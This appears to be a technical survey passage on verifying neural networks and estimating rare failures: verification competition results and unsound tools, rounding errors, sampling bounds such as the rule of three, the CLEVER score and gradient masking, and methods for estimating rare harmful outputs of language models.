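Verifying these properties of the collision-avoidance networks originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

Simple methods account for only part of this success. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, searches for counterexamples with gradient methods and then tries linear bound propagation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982.

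### What the instance counts measure

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 for two vision transformers that are about 1,800 times smaller. The VGG-16 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. They also had more computing time, with six hours for all 18, or about 20 minutes each, compared with a limit of 100 seconds for each transformer property.

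The transformers have two and three layers and classify CIFAR-10 photographs with about 60% accuracy. Each property allows every pixel value to change by at most 1/255, one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The benchmark's designers removed photographs for which a strong attack found a counterexample or a basic form of linear bound propagation easily found a proof, then drew 100 instances per network from the rest. The 61.5% success rate therefore applies to cases selected to be hard, and the true share of robust photographs may be higher or lower.

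A different set of measurements avoids this problem. To build the certified training benchmark, its designer ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One CIFAR-10 network classified 83.5% of the images correctly. For changes of up to 2/255 to each pixel value, the verifier certified 66.0% of the images and ran out of time on 6.6%. The network is therefore robust on between 66.0% and 72.6% of the images.

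A wider version of the network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the verifier certified only 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%. The wider network's robust share is between 60.3% and 74.6%, so it could be either more or less robust than the narrower one. An evaluator who compared only the certified shares would prefer the narrower network, perhaps just because it is easier to verify.

The competition grew between 2025 and 2026, but its results do not measure the rate of progress. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. A year later, the competition ranked thirteen tools on 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks, with the same points for each instance. α,β-CROWN won both times, while NeuralSAT fell from second place to fourth. Tool developers vote on which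 benchmarks enter the regular track, so the selection changes from year to year. Ladner and colleagues propose special benchmarks for tracking progress in future.

### Wrong proofs

The competition does not check proofs. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the tool reporting it supplies a valid counterexample. A false proof therefore earns 10 points unless another tool finds an input that refutes it. Under this scoring, a tool would gain on average from guessing "safe" whenever the guess had more than a 93.75% chance of going unrefuted.

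The entrant SobolBox shows that this is a practical concern. It estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and local searches, and reports the property as proved if that range contains no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox received full marks on a benchmark about aircraft taxiing, with 59 "proofs" and one counterexample, but received two penalties on the generated road images.

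On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT returned "safe" for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. No other tool refuted any of these claims, but the benchmark's designers had already removed most instances with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks, so its 200 proofs need independent confirmation.

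Two benchmarks test soundness directly. SAT ReLU consists of networks that encode logic formulas, much like the network in the previous section, so the designer knows the correct answers in advance. Four tools solved all 100 instances, which have up to 100 variables. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples hidden so that standard attacks are unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty there, and NeuralSAT received eight.

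NeuralSAT received 86 more penalties on the sentence classifiers. The organisers counted both wrong answers and missing counterexamples, so some of these penalties may not be for false proofs. Still, a program can be unsound even if the algorithm it implements is sound.

Two developers built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the language model Claude Opus 4.8. It finished second in the competition and received no penalties, which is good evidence that it works on these benchmarks, but its code has not been proved correct. An evaluator could rely on such a tool more confidently if it produced a proof that a small, separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

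### Real numbers and rounded numbers

A proof in exact arithmetic may not hold for the program that runs. For example, (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 equals x in exact arithmetic, but at x = 1 it evaluates to 0 in 32-bit floating point, which cannot represent 16,777,217. If a harm score is defined as 1 minus this expression, its value at x = 1 is 0 in exact arithmetic and 1 in the program.

In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that attackers can exploit rounding errors in a network's arithmetic. They searched systematically and found images that a network misclassified although a complete verifier had certified that it would not. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier return false proofs. Both results apply only to verifiers that ignore rounding.

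One defence is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Zhou and colleagues use it, with numbers of adjustable precision, to calculate Lipschitz constants that rounding in the verifier cannot invalidate. They acknowledge that their method does not scale to large networks, and recommend it for checking faster methods. The deployed program also rounds its calculations, so an evaluator needs to know that this rounding error is no larger than the margin τ − U. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for the tool on an ordinary processor, but not for its faster GPU mode.

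Rounding also affects counterexamples, and the competition changed its rules on them in 2026. Earlier editions accepted inputs that fell outside the stated limits by up to a small tolerance. For example, |x| is at most 1 on [−1, 1], but with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input 1.00005 would count as a counterexample to that claim. One tool could then prove the claim and another refute it, and both would be marked correct.

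Under the new rule, the input must lie exactly within X. The organisers run the network on that input in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is valid and overrides any claimed proof. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still receives its points, but the counterexample cannot be used against other tools. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because a borderline input may still give a different result on other hardware or software. For the same reason, an evaluator should test a counterexample on the deployed system before concluding that the system fails.

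### How much change each input tolerates

A verdict at one distance ε does not show what happens slightly further out, so Bosman and colleagues look for each image's critical ε, the largest amount by which every pixel value can change while the classification provably stays correct. For the network |x| with inputs in [−ε, ε] and τ = 1.5, M equals ε and the critical value is 1.5. Interval propagation gives U = 2ε, so it can certify only up to ε = 0.75. An incomplete verifier therefore gives a lower bound on the critical ε.

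With a complete verifier, we can use repeated halving to find the value at which the network becomes unsafe. If the network is safe at 0.1 and unsafe at 0.2, we test 0.15 next, and eight steps shrink the interval by a factor of 256. Bosman and colleagues test several values at once because some queries take much longer than others or never finish. They cancel queries that another result has made unnecessary.

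They applied this method to 12 classifiers of handwritten digits. For 11 of them, the critical values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms followed a normal distribution. The values for training and test images did not differ significantly. An image that tolerated large changes in one network usually did so in others. Training on adversarial examples generally improved the distributions, but for most of the resulting networks, the values no longer fit a log-normal distribution. For some networks that classify photographs or traffic signs, complete verification took too much computation to produce precise distributions.

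Such a distribution helps an evaluator estimate how robust the network will be on new images of the same kind, which a certificate for a single image cannot show. However, this part of the argument is statistical. A log-normal distribution includes values arbitrarily close to zero, so a good fit would suggest that a few images tolerate almost no change.

### Claims that a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the inputs in X, which can be a very small part of those the system will receive. The MetaRoom benchmark concerns robots that recognise indoor objects while their camera moves. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties, but these properties only allow for camera movements of roughly 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees, much less than a robot moves between two images.

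The harm score may also omit important failures. In the object detection benchmark, a property holds if at least one predicted box still identifies the original object after every allowed change. A detector that also reported several pedestrians who were not there would still pass.

The network in the proof can differ from the one people want to use. In one benchmark on database systems, the original application switches between several networks. Many verifiers cannot handle the switch, so the designers trained a single larger network instead. Other benchmarks use vision transformers with non-standard normalisation and an object detector with a much smaller core than the original. Proofs about these replacements help improve verifiers, but they do not certify the original systems.

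The language benchmark, safeNLP, combines all three problems. It is meant for filters that recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human or asks for medical advice. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units then classifies the list. The designers paraphrased each sentence automatically and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained all the versions. The property to be proved is that the network assigns every point in the box to the positive class.

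The proof covers only what happens after the conversion, so a new paraphrase can fall outside the box, where the certificate does not apply. A counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence, so refuting 662 properties does not show that 662 sentences fool the filter. All 1,080 properties concern sentences in the positive class, so a network that assigned every sentence to that class would satisfy them all and be useless as a filter.

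None of the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues describe involves a model that generates text. For a chatbot, an evaluator would need a proof that covers the whole model, a set of prompts that resembles real use, and a harm score that recognises harmful answers. The safeNLP certificates cover a small classifier that could screen a chatbot's inputs, but they place no limit on what the chatbot writes.

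## What the worst result in a sample shows

When no verifier can finish, an evaluator can still run the system on many inputs and record the highest harm score. This sampled maximum, S, is a lower bound on M, so the evaluator can reject the system if S is above τ. If S is at or below τ, how much assurance the test gives depends on how the evaluator chose the inputs.

### How many inputs can score higher

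Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from a fixed probability distribution on X. Then, for any ε between 0 and 1, the chance that more than a fraction ε of inputs score above S is at most

(1 − ε)^n.

Here "a fraction ε of inputs" means inputs with total probability ε under the tester's distribution.

To prove this, let t be the lowest value that at most a fraction ε of inputs exceed. If S is at least t, then at most a fraction ε of inputs exceed S, so the claim can fail only if all n draws score below t. Each draw scores below t with probability at most 1 − ε. If that probability were higher, at most a fraction ε of inputs would exceed some value slightly below t, and t would not be the lowest such value. Because the draws are independent, all n score below t with probability at most (1 − ε)^n.

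For ε = 0.001 and 95% confidence, we need 0.999^n ≤ 0.05, which first holds at n = 2,995. After that many draws, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that at most one input in a thousand scores above S. For ε = 10^−9, the same calculation gives about 3 billion draws, or 35 days of testing at 1,000 inputs a second.

Both numbers are close to 3/ε because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, its probability is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Here the event is a score above τ. If no draw scores above τ, then S is at most τ, so the fraction of inputs scoring above τ is no larger than the fraction scoring above S. The result for the sampled maximum is slightly more general than the rule of three, because the tester does not have to choose a threshold in advance.

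The proof assumes nothing about the system itself, which may be a network of any size or even a discontinuous function, but it assumes that the draws are independent of the system. If developers fix the failures a test reveals and then rerun it on the same inputs, a clean result no longer supports the 3/n claim. The claim also applies only to the distribution the tester used, and an attacker who chooses inputs deliberately may use the remaining one in a thousand inputs every time.

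### A spike of any height

The guarantee limits how many inputs score above S but not how far above S they score. Let X be [0,1] and let h equal 0.2 everywhere except on an interval of length 2 × 10^−7 around 0.7. On that interval, h rises in a straight line to H and falls back to 0.2. This h is continuous, and M = H.

If a tester draws 2,995 inputs uniformly, the probability that all of them miss the spike is 0.9994. When they all miss, the sampled maximum is 0.2, and the tester correctly concludes that at most 0.1% of inputs score higher but can't tell from the sample whether the spike's height H is 0.3 or a billion.

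Analyzing the same scores differently cannot help. Suppose a rule turns a list of scores into an upper bound on M, and returns B when given 2,995 scores of 0.2. If H is greater than B, the rule returns a false bound 99.94% of the time. A sample can therefore support an upper bound on M only when combined with another fact about h that rules out such spikes.

### Violations in power-flow networks

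Trained systems can also have peaks that a sample misses. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, studied neural networks that predict the cheapest way to run an electricity grid's generators for a given demand. A prediction may exceed a generator's limits or overload a transmission line. The harm score is the largest violation, in megawatts.

The researchers used seven standard grids with 9 to 300 buses, the connection points for generators and loads. They let each load vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum and drew 100,000 combinations of loads. For each grid, they trained five networks with three hidden layers of 50 units. They then compared the worst violation among all the samples with the exact worst case, which they calculated by mixed-integer programming. The table gives averages over the five networks, in megawatts.

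| Buses | Generator limits, worst sample | Generator limits, exact | Line limits, worst sample | Line limits, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

The abstract describes the exact values as up to one order of magnitude larger than the sampled ones, which understates the largest ratios. The average ratio is 6.7, but the ratio for line limits on the 118-bus grid is 32.7. For another measure, the distance between the predicted and optimal generator settings, the ratio reaches 37.9 on the 57-bus grid.

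These results are compatible with the rule of three. The researchers kept 20,000 of the samples out of training, so only about 0.015% of load combinations should give a violation larger than the worst one found in those samples. This figure is approximate because they spread the samples more evenly than independent sampling would. The large violations must therefore occupy a very small part of X.

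Venzke and colleagues found that the worst inputs lay on the boundary of X, and independent draws rarely come near its corners. If the 99 loads of the 118-bus grid are drawn independently, the chance that every load falls in the top tenth of its range is 10^−99. Such inputs may still matter in use, because many loads rise together in a real cold spell.

The exact calculation also led Venzke and colleagues to a remedy, which was to train networks on the full range of loads but use them only on a range narrower by 8 percentage points at each end. This cut every worst case to less than 20% of its former value on the three grids they examined. On the 57-bus grid, where no sample overloaded a line, the calculation proved that no input in X could overload one. Solving for the worst violations took 1.4 minutes on average, after 3.4 minutes of preparation, so an evaluator has little reason to rely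 on sampling alone for networks this small.

### Adding a known Lipschitz constant

A known Lipschitz constant L excludes narrow spikes. The bracket derived earlier for a grid also holds for tested inputs in any other arrangement. If every input in X lies within r of a tested one, then

S ≤ M ≤ S + L × r.

With L = 10, the spike from the earlier example could rise only one millionth above 0.2.

For L = 10 and X = [0,1], a grid of 50 inputs gives r = 0.01 and a bracket 0.1 wide. Random draws need more inputs. If we divide [0,1] into 100 cells of length 0.01, the draws cover X when every cell contains one, and 757 draws achieve this with a probability of at least 95%. The tester can then sort the inputs and check the gaps between them. If no gap is too wide, the upper bound is proven and no longer depends on chance.

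A tester who accepts a 5% chance of error needs fewer draws, because only one has to fall within 0.01 of a worst input x*. Each draw does so with probability at least 0.01, even if x* is at the edge of X, so 299 draws are enough. But nobody can check whether any draw fell near x*, because x* is unknown.

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, derive a bound of this second kind for inputs with d numbers. It takes the chance of a draw near x* to be the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius Δ/L, where Δ is the acceptable error. In 784 dimensions, the size of a small image of a digit, even a ball of radius 1 has a volume of only about 10^−653, compared with 1 for the unit cube. The true chance can be smaller, because the formula counts the whole ball, and a ball around a corner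 of the cube lies mostly outside it. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli acknowledge that the bound becomes too loose in high dimensions. Checking coverage is no easier, since the number of tests grows as fast as for the grids discussed earlier.

The evaluator also needs a correct value of L. For a smooth function, the best L is the largest size the gradient reaches in X, so finding it is another worst-case problem. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, prove that even a rough estimate can be hard to compute. Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of satisfiability, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost as fast as the size of the network. Their own method, LipMIP, finds the exact constant by mixed-integer programming and gives a valid upper bound if stopped early. They do not expect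 it to scale to the largest image classifiers.

### Estimating the constant from samples

In 2018, researchers proposed estimating L with extreme value statistics, which is used to infer from the largest values in a sample how much larger values can get. If h(x) = x and a tester draws nine inputs uniformly from [0,1], the largest is 0.9 on average. Increasing the sampled maximum by a ninth gives 1 on average, which is M. This correction works because scores are spread evenly up to M, which the tester has to know or assume.

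A theorem of Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko makes the weaker assumption that the maximum of n draws, suitably rescaled, approaches some fixed distribution as n grows. That distribution must then belong to one of three families. Every distribution in one of these, the reverse Weibull family, has a highest possible value. A statistician can fit a member of this family to many sampled maxima and use its highest possible value to estimate the true maximum.

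Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built a robustness score called CLEVER on this idea. For an image and a wrong class, the calculation has five steps:

1. Compute the margin g, which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the wrong class.
2. Draw 1,024 random points within a fixed distance R of the image, compute the size of the gradient of g at each, and keep the largest.
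3. Repeat the second step 500 times, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 gradients.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima and take its highest possible value as the estimate of L.
5. Divide the margin at the original image by this estimate. The result, capped at R, is the CLEVER score.

If the estimate were the true constant, the score would be a certified distance. With a margin of 2 and an estimate of L = 10, no change smaller than 0.2 could alter the predicted class. But if the true constant is 40, a change of just over 0.05 might be enough.

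The original experiments already contained false bounds. Weng and colleagues tested 100 images on each of three large photo classifiers and compared the scores with the sizes of the changes that a strong attack had found. In the hardest setting for CLEVER, the score was larger than a successful change for 4% of the images on two of the networks and for 25% on the third, Inception-v3. They note that the excess was usually small. But these percentages count only the errors that the attack exposed, so the true error rates may be higher.

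The researchers also checked that the reverse Weibull distribution fitted the 500 maxima, and it did for almost every image. A good fit only weakly supports the estimate of L, because L may depend on gradients missing from the sample. In the example of the spike of height H, the scores satisfy the condition of the limit theorem, with H as the highest possible value, but the theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit. With 2,995 draws, nearly every sample consists entirely of scores of 0.2, and no fit to them can recover H.

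Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructs a failure of this kind. He rounds each input number up to the next of 255 levels before passing it to an ordinary network that is easy to fool. Rounding barely changes the network's behavior but makes its gradient zero at almost every point, so CLEVER rates it as extremely robust.

A staircase is not continuous, and CLEVER is meant only for functions with a Lipschitz constant. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp that takes up a fraction δ of the step. For an input of one number and δ = 10^−9, the chance that any of 512,000 random points lands on a ramp is about 1 in 2,000. The slope on the ramps is a billion times that of the original input, but nearly every sample of this size would contain only slopes of zero.

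He adds that rounding inside a computer can have the same effect by accident. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user with a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that they intended the score for evaluators who can inspect the network. Such evaluators can recognise the rounding step and calculate gradients as if it were absent. When the researchers tried this on a 121-layer classifier, reducing each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 lowered the average score for randomly chosen wrong classes from 0.356 to 0.262, so the rounding no longer made the network look more robust.

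The reply deals with staircases that the evaluator knows about. Goodfellow had already acknowledged that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if the user finds and removes the cause of the problem. But nothing identifies the steep regions that arise during training, and the score is still an estimate even when the gradients are correct. Jordan and Dimakis describe such methods as heuristics without provable guarantees, and the exact constants from LipMIP can be used to measure their errors on small networks.

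*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that the points where ReLU units switch on or off can also make estimates from gradient norms inaccurate. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x everywhere and so has slope 1. The software library PyTorch takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0, so it computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. Random points almost never fall exactly where a unit switches, so the missed steep regions are the more serious problem for CLEVER.

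### Sampled ranges inside a proof

More recent work puts the sampling inside a verifier. To tighten the upper bound U from linear bound propagation, Marzari and colleagues replace the proved range for each unit's input with a sampled one, in a method called PT-LiRPA:

1. Draw many inputs uniformly from X, run the network on them, and record the lowest and highest input to each unit.
2. Widen each range at both ends by a margin from extreme value statistics. The margin depends on the gap between the two most extreme values, on how the other extreme values are spaced, and on p, the accepted chance of error at each end.
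3. Propagate linear bounds through the network as if the ranges were proved.

The paper illustrates the method on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each, using 10,000 samples. Direct calculation gives an exact maximum of 18 + 6/7, or about 18.86, although the paper prints 18.89.

| Method | Lowest output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −33 | 18.86 |
| Interval propagation | −56 | 32 |
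| Linear bound propagation | −42 | 24.3 |
| Samples of the output | −32.82 | 18.80 |
| Samples of the output, with margins | −34.02 | 18.83 |
| PT-LiRPA, with margins | −34.91 | 24.3 |

Even with the margin, sampling the output directly slightly missed the true maximum. PT-LiRPA's range contained all the true outputs, and its lower bound was much tighter than the one from ordinary linear bound propagation.

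But the final step cannot correct a range that is too narrow. Suppose that, for the earlier network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], sampling gives both units a range of [−0.9, 0.9]. Their upper lines are then (x + 0.9)/2 and (0.9 − x)/2, which add up to 0.9. The method would certify the network as safe for τ = 0.95, although its score at x = 1 is 1. The result therefore depends on whether the margins are wide enough.

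The paper offers two guarantees for the ranges. The simpler one leaves out the margins and uses the formula for the sampled maximum, which the paper takes from 1942 work by Samuel Wilks. This guarantee allows a small fraction of inputs to fall outside each range and, as the paper points out, doesn't limit how far outside they fall. The paper also applies the formula to both ends of a range at once, but the formula is correct only for one end. With 2,995 draws, the chance that more than 0.1% of inputs fall outside a two-ended range can be about 20% instead of 5%. About 4,740 draws would restore the 95% confidence.

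The stronger guarantee includes the margins and covers every input in X. Each range is correct with probability at least 1 − 2p, so all m ranges are correct with probability at least 1 − 2mp. This assumes that the extreme values already follow their limiting distribution closely, which a finite sample cannot confirm.

The guarantee depends heavily on the number of units. One of the paper's test networks has two layers of 1,024 units, so m is 2,048. With p = 0.01, the formula gives 1 − 40.96, which is negative and so guarantees nothing. Reaching 99% confidence for the whole network requires a p of about 2.4 in a million. The margins are then thousands of times wider than at p = 0.01, because they grow roughly in proportion to 1/p.

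Marzari and colleagues report that their main comparison used a confidence of at least 99% for the whole network. Averaged over ten images, PT-LiRPA accepted changes of up to 0.0558 per pixel for the network just described, compared with 0.0357 for an older method that gives real proofs. On other networks, the improvement was up to 3.62 times. But in a separate experiment on the same network, the bounds became looser than those of a proof-based method once 1 − p exceeded 0.995. The two results are hard to reconcile, because 99% confidence for the whole network requires a 1 − p of about 0.9999976. An evaluator should ask which p produced a given bound before accepting the stated confidence.

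The experiments do give some evidence that the ranges are good in practice. For one image, the paper compares PT-LiRPA's range for each of the network's ten outputs with the exact range, and PT-LiRPA's range contains the exact one every time. The sampling took less than a second in total. The method could help an evaluator decide which unsolved cases deserve a longer run of a complete verifier, and the paper presents it as a complement to formal proof.

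### What a failed attack shows

An attack searches deliberately for high scores. Projected gradient descent starts from a random point in X and calculates whether raising or lowering each input number would increase h. It then moves every number a small step in that direction, returns any number that has left its range in X to the edge of that range, and repeats.

Gradient search can be far more effective than random testing. Suppose an input consists of 3,072 numbers between −1 and 1, and h is their average. The worst case is the maximum, 1, which occurs when every number is 1. Random averages cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/96, so the highest average among a million random inputs is only about 0.05. The gradient points towards the maximum from every input, and the search reaches it within a few steps.

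On the spike function, the same search is no better than random draws. The gradient is zero wherever h = 0.2, so a search that starts there never moves.

The rule of three still applies to an attack if the starting points are independent draws. Each starting point's score is then the highest h that the search reaches from it. If 2,995 searches all stay at or below τ, then with 95% confidence at most 0.1% of starting points lead this attack to a failure. In the averaging example, this result would be excellent evidence that no failure exists, because every starting point leads to the maximum. In the spike example, it would add almost nothing to random testing. An evaluator usually does not know which example a real network resembles more.

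By the likelihood-ratio argument, a failed attack is stronger evidence of safety the more often the attack succeeds on unsafe systems. If the prior probability of safety is 0.9, a failed attack raises it to 0.989 when the attack succeeds on 90% of comparable unsafe systems, but only to 0.918 when it succeeds on 20%.

An evaluator can measure this success rate on networks for which a complete verifier has determined whether a counterexample exists. In the 2026 verification competition, the minimal tool that relied on gradient search found about 85% as many counterexamples as the winner. A rate measured on small networks is better than a guess, but it may not hold for large ones.

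The rate can be much lower if the system makes gradients uninformative, as Goodfellow's staircase does. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) explains that evaluators who suspect such gradient masking have to design a special attack strong enough to find the inputs that standard attacks miss, which is often slow and far from obvious. The paper argues for a measure of how much a network masks its gradients, so that evaluators could detect the problem without a new attack for each defence.

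An evaluator can therefore strengthen the search by using attacks that do not rely on gradients, giving the attacker full knowledge of the system, and having people other than the developers design the attack. Adding steps is not enough on its own. The evaluator can also test the search by enlarging X until it contains images that clearly belong to another class. Some inputs in the larger set must then change the classifier's answer, unless the classifier cannot tell the classes apart at all. If the attack still finds none, its failure to find any in the original X is not evidence of safety.

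Training can also weaken the evidence. Worst-case training lowers h in the regions its own attack searches, so the network may resist that attack but remain vulnerable to others, as Weng and colleagues point out. Different attacks can also share a weakness. If ten attacks all follow gradients and the gradients are masked, all ten will fail for the same reason, so the evaluator cannot multiply their likelihood ratios as though the tests were independent.

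## Estimating rare harmful outputs of language models

A language model that samples from the full softmax distribution can write any text, so an evaluator learns more from the probability of a harmful output than from the severity of the worst possible one. Let p(x) be the probability that the model's reply to prompt x is harmful. If we use p(x) as the harm score, the worst-case value M is the maximum of p(x) over all prompts in X, and τ is the highest value of p(x) that the evaluator will accept.

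Both the prompt and the tokens in the reply can be chosen at random. Suppose that models A and B each produce one harmful reply per million uses, averaged over the prompts that users send. Model A has a one-in-a-million chance of replying harmfully to every prompt, so M, the highest chance for any prompt, is 10^−6. Model B always replies harmfully to one prompt in a million and never to the others, so M is 1. Someone who knows one of B's bad prompts can get a harmful reply every time, but would have to ask A about a million times. A tester who keeps sending B the same ordinary prompt will never see a failure. An estimate of a harm probability is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether the prompts, the replies or both were random.

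### What a million clean tests allow

Suppose a tester draws a million prompts from the distribution that users will send, samples one reply to each and finds no harm. By the rule of three, the probability of harm per use is at most about 3 × 10^−6, with 95% confidence. If the deployed model answers 100 million prompts, the expected number of failures could be as high as 300 (10^8 × 3 × 10^−6) under this bound, though the true number may be zero. To lower the bound to one expected failure, the tester would need about 300 million tests without a harmful reply.

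Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) that people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion uses a day, the same clean test would be consistent with 3,000 expected failures daily. Even if a model is used only a million times a day and each use has a one-in-a-million chance of harm, the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 63%.

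The calculation assumes that the tester labels every reply correctly. If the judge, which is usually another language model, catches only 80% of harmful replies, the bound rises from 3 × 10^−6 to 3.75 × 10^−6. False alarms are a bigger problem when estimating a very small probability. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, the estimate will be near 10^−4 even for a model that never produces a harmful reply.

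### Searching for prompts that trigger a rare output

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) posed the problem in a form that later researchers have adopted. A model that always outputs its most probable next token receives random prompts, and the task is to estimate how often it outputs a chosen target token. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of random prompts, such as strings of Python code fragments. For each distribution they ran about 4.3 billion prompts to find the true probabilities, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually miss the target token and give an estimate of zero.

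Importance sampling draws from an altered distribution in which the rare event is common, then corrects for the alteration. Let P(z) be the probability of a sample z under the original distribution and Q(z) its probability under the altered one. The estimate is the average, over the altered samples, of

P(z)/Q(z) if the event occurs, and 0 if it does not.

Suppose only one prompt triggers the event, with P = 10^−6 and Q = 0.5. Among 100 samples from the altered distribution, about 50 are this prompt, and each has a weight of 10^−6/0.5 = 2 × 10^−6. The estimate is 50 × 2 × 10^−6/100 = 10^−6, which matches the event's true probability.

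The average over many runs is correct whenever Q is positive for every sample that can trigger the event, but nearly every run may still give an estimate that is too low. Suppose another prompt triggers the event, with P = 10^−5, and the altered distribution gives it only Q = 10^−9. The true probability is then 1.1 × 10^−5. Almost every run of 100 samples misses the new prompt and gives an estimate of about 10^−6. About one run in 10 million includes it and gives an estimate of about 100, which is impossible for a probability. These rare runs raise the average to the true probability, but an evaluator who does a single run will almost certainly underestimate the risk by a factor of about 11.

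Wu and Hilton built Q in two ways. The first method raises the probability of tokens that tend to increase the target's score, treating each position in the prompt separately. The second takes a random walk through prompts, changing one token at a time and favouring prompts where the target scores highly, so it can exploit combinations of tokens. The random walk did better on the larger models, and the first method did better on the smaller ones.

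Both methods have to find a prompt that produces the target output, so a positive estimate comes with an example proving that the output can occur. If the search finds no such prompt, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton point out that this estimate can be badly wrong even when the probability is easy to work out. For example, SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits, and nobody has a practical way to find an input that produces a given output. A search would therefore return zero, although treating the output as random gives the sensible estimate 2^−256.

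### Extrapolating from internal activations

Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which avoids the search. Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. The better of their two versions, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the activations just before the output for many ordinary prompts. It splits each record into two components that are uncorrelated across the sample, then combines every first component with every second one. 65,536 records give about 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

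For example, suppose a model produces the target when the components a and b sum to at least 10. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, one has a = 6, another has b = 5, and all other values are below 4. No prompt in the sample produces the target, but one of the million combinations of a sampled a with a sampled b does, so the estimate is 10^−6. This is reasonable if a and b are independent, but the true probability is zero if a large a never occurs with a large b. Uncorrelated quantities can depend on each other in this way, so the method doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate.

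Importance sampling gave the best estimates overall, followed by QLD, an extrapolation method. The other extrapolation method, which fits a normal curve to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit, barely beat giving the same estimate every time. Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation because it could help remove failures nobody has found. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate, by contrast, amounts to finding bad prompts and training on them, which developers already do.

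Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ran a new method on the same models and prompt distributions. It samples the activations directly:

1. Fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations of ordinary prompts and draw many points from it.
2. Score each point by how far the target token is ahead of its strongest competitor. The score is negative when another token wins.
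3. Set a threshold that some of the points reach, discard the rest and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Move the points at random, rejecting any move that takes a point below the threshold.
5. Raise the threshold and repeat until it reaches zero, then multiply together the shares that survived each round.

If half of the points survive each of 20 rounds, the estimate is 2^−20, or about one in a million. The method doesn't require observing a one-in-a-million event directly, because each round involves only an event of probability one half.

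Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD overestimated, especially for those tokens. The new method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method was the best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better than the new method.

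An evaluator who fears missing a danger might therefore choose QLD, but its tendency to overestimate was observed in three small models, and it could underestimate on another. Parulekar and Liu also criticise the original scoring, which was undefined for estimates of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator who needs an estimate doesn't have.

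The true probabilities used in this comparison are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with probability 10^−9 appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so its estimated probability has a relative standard error of about 48%. Extreme activations in the new method may also correspond to no actual prompt, in which case part of the estimate would come from failures that cannot happen. Parulekar and Liu present their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

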